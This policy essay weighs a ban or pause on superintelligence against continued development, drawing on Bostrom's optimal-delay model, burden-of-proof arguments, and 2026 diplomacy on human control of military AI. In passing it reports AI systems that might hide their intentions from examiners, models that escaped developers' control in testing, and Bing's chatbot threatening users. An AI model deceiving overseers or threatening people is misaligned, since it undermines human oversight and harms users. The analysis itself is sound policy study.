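Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country could easily check whether an officer on the other side had really made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed. They could still agree because both leaders presumably want to stay in command of their own forces, which gives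 each a reason to keep the promise even without being able to verify that the other does.

On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His remarks suggest that he thinks control is very likely. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi sounds more worried, but he also assumes that people can keep control. He has also promoted open-source AI, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

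People disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race, and warns that doing so might provoke Beijing into one. Roussel and colleagues mention that critics of a ban point to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. His announcement shows what one large company wants, but a government could allow such a plan without sharing its goal.

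American restrictions on chips could make a ban both easier and harder to keep. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that China was buying few of the chips it could still get because it was trying to make its own, and guessed that China was many years behind. If he is right, America could pause for a while without being overtaken. But the restrictions also give China more reason to build its own chip factories, which inspectors would also have to watch. Roussel and colleagues' model implies that the state further behind also has more reason to cheat.

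Some people in the industry say they would stop if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same (Hunt 2026, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). In the game, a player who puts p below 87% and does not trust the others has this preference. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and neither has said publicly that he would stop if the other did.

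## What each side takes as the default, and who must prove what

AI development continues unless somebody stops it, so in most political arguments the people who want to stop it have to supply the reasons. Neither Trump nor Xi, for example, has had to defend letting it continue. Advocates of a ban take as their default the present world, in which nobody has built superintelligence, and think that anyone who wants to build it should first show that doing so is safe.

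The conditional ban in the open letter of October 2025 puts the burden on builders in this way. Opponents take continued development as the default. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, prefers a presumption in favour of innovation. (He is not the Barnett who works at MIRI.)

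Some people accept that presumption but make an exception for AI. *We're not ready* starts from a "strong default" that technological progress is good, but puts the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers build AI fairly soon on the present course. Some AI developers now accept part of the burden of proof too. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards to meet.

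Neither default is a neutral starting point. Under a ban, people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and other dangerous technologies would keep improving. Without a ban, companies would release more capable models every few months, which changes the world much faster than most laws do.

### The same doubt, two verdicts

Suppose two officials agree that there is a 50% chance that engineers could control a superintelligence and a 50% chance that a ban would hold. One works under a law that allows building one only if developers show that control is at least 95% likely, so she refuses permission. The other works under a law that allows restrictions only if the government shows that they are at least 95% likely to work, so he lets the developers go ahead.

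More uncertainty helps whichever side doesn't have to prove its case. Advocates of a ban therefore benefit from theorems about what nobody can verify inside a model, and their opponents benefit from doubts about what inspectors can verify in a foreign country.

Existing law uses both arrangements. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but most software can be sold until somebody shows that it does harm. Drug law is stricter partly because a bad drug can kill people before anyone notices, and partly because the manufacturer is best placed to test it. Both reasons apply to superintelligence, though a drug company can limit the risk of a trial to a few hundred people, which a developer of superintelligence may not be able to do.

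### Two double standards

Each side also holds the other's plan to a higher standard than its own. Yampolskiy, for example, rejects partial safety where extinction is possible, but he supports a ban that no police force could enforce perfectly.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues against licensing the developers of AI models, on the grounds that only bombing data centres and watching every computer in the world could ensure compliance with safety rules. But he would consider letting everyone have the most powerful models, because "most people are not Bad Guys" and the rest of society could use the same models to defend itself. He therefore holds regulation to a stricter standard than openness, rejecting licensing over a few violators while tolerating a few malicious users of open models.

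Advocates of a ban can defend their double standard by pointing out that extinction is irreversible. A government that bans superintelligence by mistake can repeal the law, and people will still know how to make chips. If only one of two mistakes is permanent, it makes sense to demand much more evidence before risking that one.

The permanence of losing control is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't explain why a ban can be imperfect when safety research can't. If somebody breaks the ban and builds an uncontrollable system, the result is just as permanent. An advocate of a ban has to argue that even a ban some people break would leave people safer than no ban, and must then accept that imperfect safety research might also leave them safer. Delay has permanent effects too, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

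Opponents can reply that a ban would do certain harm to prevent a speculative catastrophe. It would stop work that people are doing now, and it would require inspectors and prosecutions from the first day. Matthew Barnett found the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe abstract and remote from evidence about how real AI systems behave. Opponents can also argue that a government that gave up something useful whenever somebody described a disaster would soon have given up most useful things.

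He was writing before the break-ins of 2026, which supply some of the missing evidence. The losses from a ban are also not all certain. Those that are certain are fairly small if the ban covers only superintelligence, because nobody has it yet. The enormous losses, such as a long wait for a cure for ageing, are as speculative as the catastrophe, because both depend on what a machine that doesn't exist would do. Opponents who count the delay of such cures against a ban can't consistently dismiss the danger as speculation.

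### Hirschman and Demsetz

In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against reform and found three that recurred. The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing, the perversity thesis is that it will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something people already value. Critics such as Vilfredo Pareto made the futility argument when governments extended the vote, saying that a small elite would go on ruling whatever the voters did.

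Hirschman did not think such arguments were always wrong, but he noticed that people often declare a reform futile before anyone has had time to learn from its failures and adjust it. He also noticed that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that society hardly responds to intervention and the second that it responds violently.

Howard calls the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective" but also warns that it could lead to society's destruction. He can reconcile the two claims by saying that the rules would fail against rich companies, governments and thieves but work against everyone else. But then the rules would have a very large effect, and his real complaint is that the effect would be bad.

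Advocates of a ban use the same arguments against safety research. Hunt thinks such research cannot solve the problem (a futility thesis) and encourages developers to carry on (a perversity thesis). Hirschman also found a version of futility among progressives, who liked to say that resistance was useless because history was on their side. Prisco's belief that nobody can stop superintelligence is an argument of this kind. Neither Hunt nor Prisco shows that the efforts they consider futile would have almost no effect.

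In 1969 another economist, Harold Demsetz, criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy. Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in research compared with an ideal arrangement. Demsetz objected that this was no reason to prefer government funding, because a real government would also fall short of the ideal. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

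Advocates of a ban fail Demsetz's test when they compare careless companies with a ban that everybody obeys. A real ban might exempt armies, employ inspectors who make mistakes and last longer than it should. Opponents fail it when they compare a ban that some developers evade with development by responsible companies that catch their errors in time, because real companies are in a hurry and some have already lost control of their models during testing. Koonin passes when he defends imperfect but useful treaties, though he judges a comprehensive treaty more harshly.

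Demsetz's approach requires only an estimate of how each arrangement would turn out, so it needs no default or burden of proof. People argue about the burden of proof largely because nobody has reliable estimates.

### What Bostrom counts as the cost of waiting

Bostrom tries to supply such an estimate for people alive today. He gives an average person without superintelligence a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, which falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Launching now carries a risk p₀ of killing everyone, and research reduces this risk at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

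(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁ years.

The expression before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. Bostrom also works out the delay for people who discount the future, so that each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. Each cell below gives the best delay without discounting, and then with it.

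| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now; launch now | Launch now; never launch | Launch now; never launch |
| **1%** | Launch now; launch now | Launch now; 29 years | 14 years; 76 years |
| **10%** | 8 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |

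Discounting matters most when research achieves little. A 3% discount lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count. Under Bostrom's other adjustments, the limit would rise again to about 72% if life after the launch were twice as good as life now. If medicine added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33% even without discounting.

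Putting t* back into the risk gives (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on the starting risk. If research cuts the danger by 10% a year, the average person does best to wait until it reaches 19% and then launch, whether it began at 50% or 99%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but deaths during the year would roughly offset that gain.

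People with less time left should accept more risk. On the same assumptions, someone who expects to live another 10 years would launch at a 48% risk, while someone who expects another 60 would wait until the risk fell to 13%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay. A young person could fairly object that the old would be risking her life as well as their own.

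Matthew Barnett recalls that Bostrom considered the same question on utilitarian grounds two decades ago, counting everyone who might ever live. Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. The two papers give such different answers mainly because they count different people.

Bostrom admits that medical progress without superintelligence could change his answer. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the likelihood matters a good deal in judging a ban on superintelligence alone, because such a ban would leave researchers free to use weaker AI in medicine.

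### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett worries that a pause would last too long. He gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Scientists lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, but bans on human cloning have no end in sight. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Barnett also lists the halt in nuclear tests that began in 1958, but this is a poor example because the Soviet Union broke it three years later.

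He gives two reasons why an AI pause might go the same way. First, if companies must prove their systems are safe, he doubts they could do so within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from a careful examiner. Second, the longer a pause lasts, the more computing power and unused methods accumulate, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments would foresee this and might prefer to extend the pause.

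Matthew Barnett thinks states would probably need a world government with police powers over research to keep an AI pause going for decades. He estimates that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 operations to train, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. One reader replied that states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies.

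The reader's reply is more convincing for democracies than for the world as a whole. It also shows a conflict between two objections to a pause, that governments might abandon it when it becomes expensive and that it might last forever. An opponent can fear both outcomes, but they can't both be very likely.

Bostrom describes a self-limiting pause, in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions and resumes when a competitor catches up. He adds that the leaders are now only a few months apart. A legislature could also write an expiry date into the law, which would suit people who want time for research but not those who think control is impossible.

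### Power for those allowed to build

Howard objects to licensing mainly because it would give people inside the licensed companies far more power than everyone else. A powerful AI model is a general-purpose tool, so a company can make it safe for the public only by offering a restricted service and keeping the full model to itself. People inside the company could also use the full model to build the next one, so their advantage would grow, and the licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world.

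He expected others to get the full models anyway. Thieves would copy them, and any very large company and most governments could afford to train one from scratch, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Ordinary people would be left without access. He wanted rules on how AI is used, and he wanted companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

This argument is stronger against licensing than against a ban, because a ban gives no company the advantage of being allowed to build a superintelligence. But Bostrom warns that a ban with an exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where there would be less openness and a greater danger of a coup. That would bring back Howard's problem in a worse form. Inspectors would also have power that they could abuse, even if nobody built a superintelligence.

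Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against this claim.

### How much evidence to wait for

Many opponents of regulation say they would accept it once there was evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new kinds of rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

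Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can keep people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used in court. A good safety record may also mean only that a disaster hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

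Present calls for evidence have been compared with the tobacco debate, in which a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can exploit a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is insincere.

The remedy that Casper and colleagues propose supports a ban less than its advocates might hope. They distinguish rules about *what* developers may do with their systems from rules about *how* they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, which would include a ban. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would produce the missing knowledge at little cost. Koonin wants similar records, so people who disagree about a ban could agree on these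 measures.

The length of a delay can also depend on evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system's risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and testers examine the system repeatedly as research makes it safer. Its chance of failing each test equals its risk. The best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. They would be even weaker for a system that hides its intentions, like the one Matthew Barnett describes.

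Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She doubts that governments could stop development at the exact moment it became dangerous, since a halt takes time to arrange and companies would keep going meanwhile. She also thinks one pause would make the next easier, because the arrangements would already exist and the public would have seen that institutions can affect the course of technology. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that waiting for human-level AI would make a pause harder. That seems likely, because companies and armies would by then depend on the technology much more.

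Bostrom, by contrast, fears that if governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. The pandemic offers some support for both views, since governments learned to impose restrictions quickly and many people became unwilling to accept them again. A pause in AI training would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown, which favours Grace's view.

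In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions whether agreement is as hard to reach as people suppose. She notes that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the AI race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

### Which costs remain if control is impossible

How much people would lose by banning superintelligence depends on whether they could ever control it. The right-hand column is based on the assumptions that nobody could control it and that losing control would be catastrophic.

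| Cost of a ban or long pause | If people could eventually control a superintelligence | If nobody ever could |
|---|---|---|
| **Cures that only a superintelligence could find** | Large, and growing with every year of delay | None, because nobody would live to use them |
| **Useful work by weaker AI that the ban also stops** | Remains | Remains |
| **The pause becomes permanent** | People lose everything a superintelligence could have given them | No loss from the lack of a superintelligence |
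| **Surveillance and policing** | Remains, but could end when control is possible | Remains for as long as the ban does |
| **Power for those allowed to build** | Could be greater than any government's | None from superintelligence itself, but some from weaker systems |

Bostrom notes that people might survive losing control to a misaligned superintelligence. If so, on his assumptions, launching one could be worth it even if it were certain to be misaligned. Someone who, like Prisco, expects an uncontrolled machine to be kind should therefore count in full the cures that would be lost by not building it.

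Whether control is impossible or only very unlikely also matters. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of success, that failure kills everyone and that research will never improve the odds. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching immediately still gives an average of 140 more years of life, against 40 without superintelligence. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, never launching is better by a wide margin. If the chance of success is zero, launching gives an average of zero years, with or without discounting.
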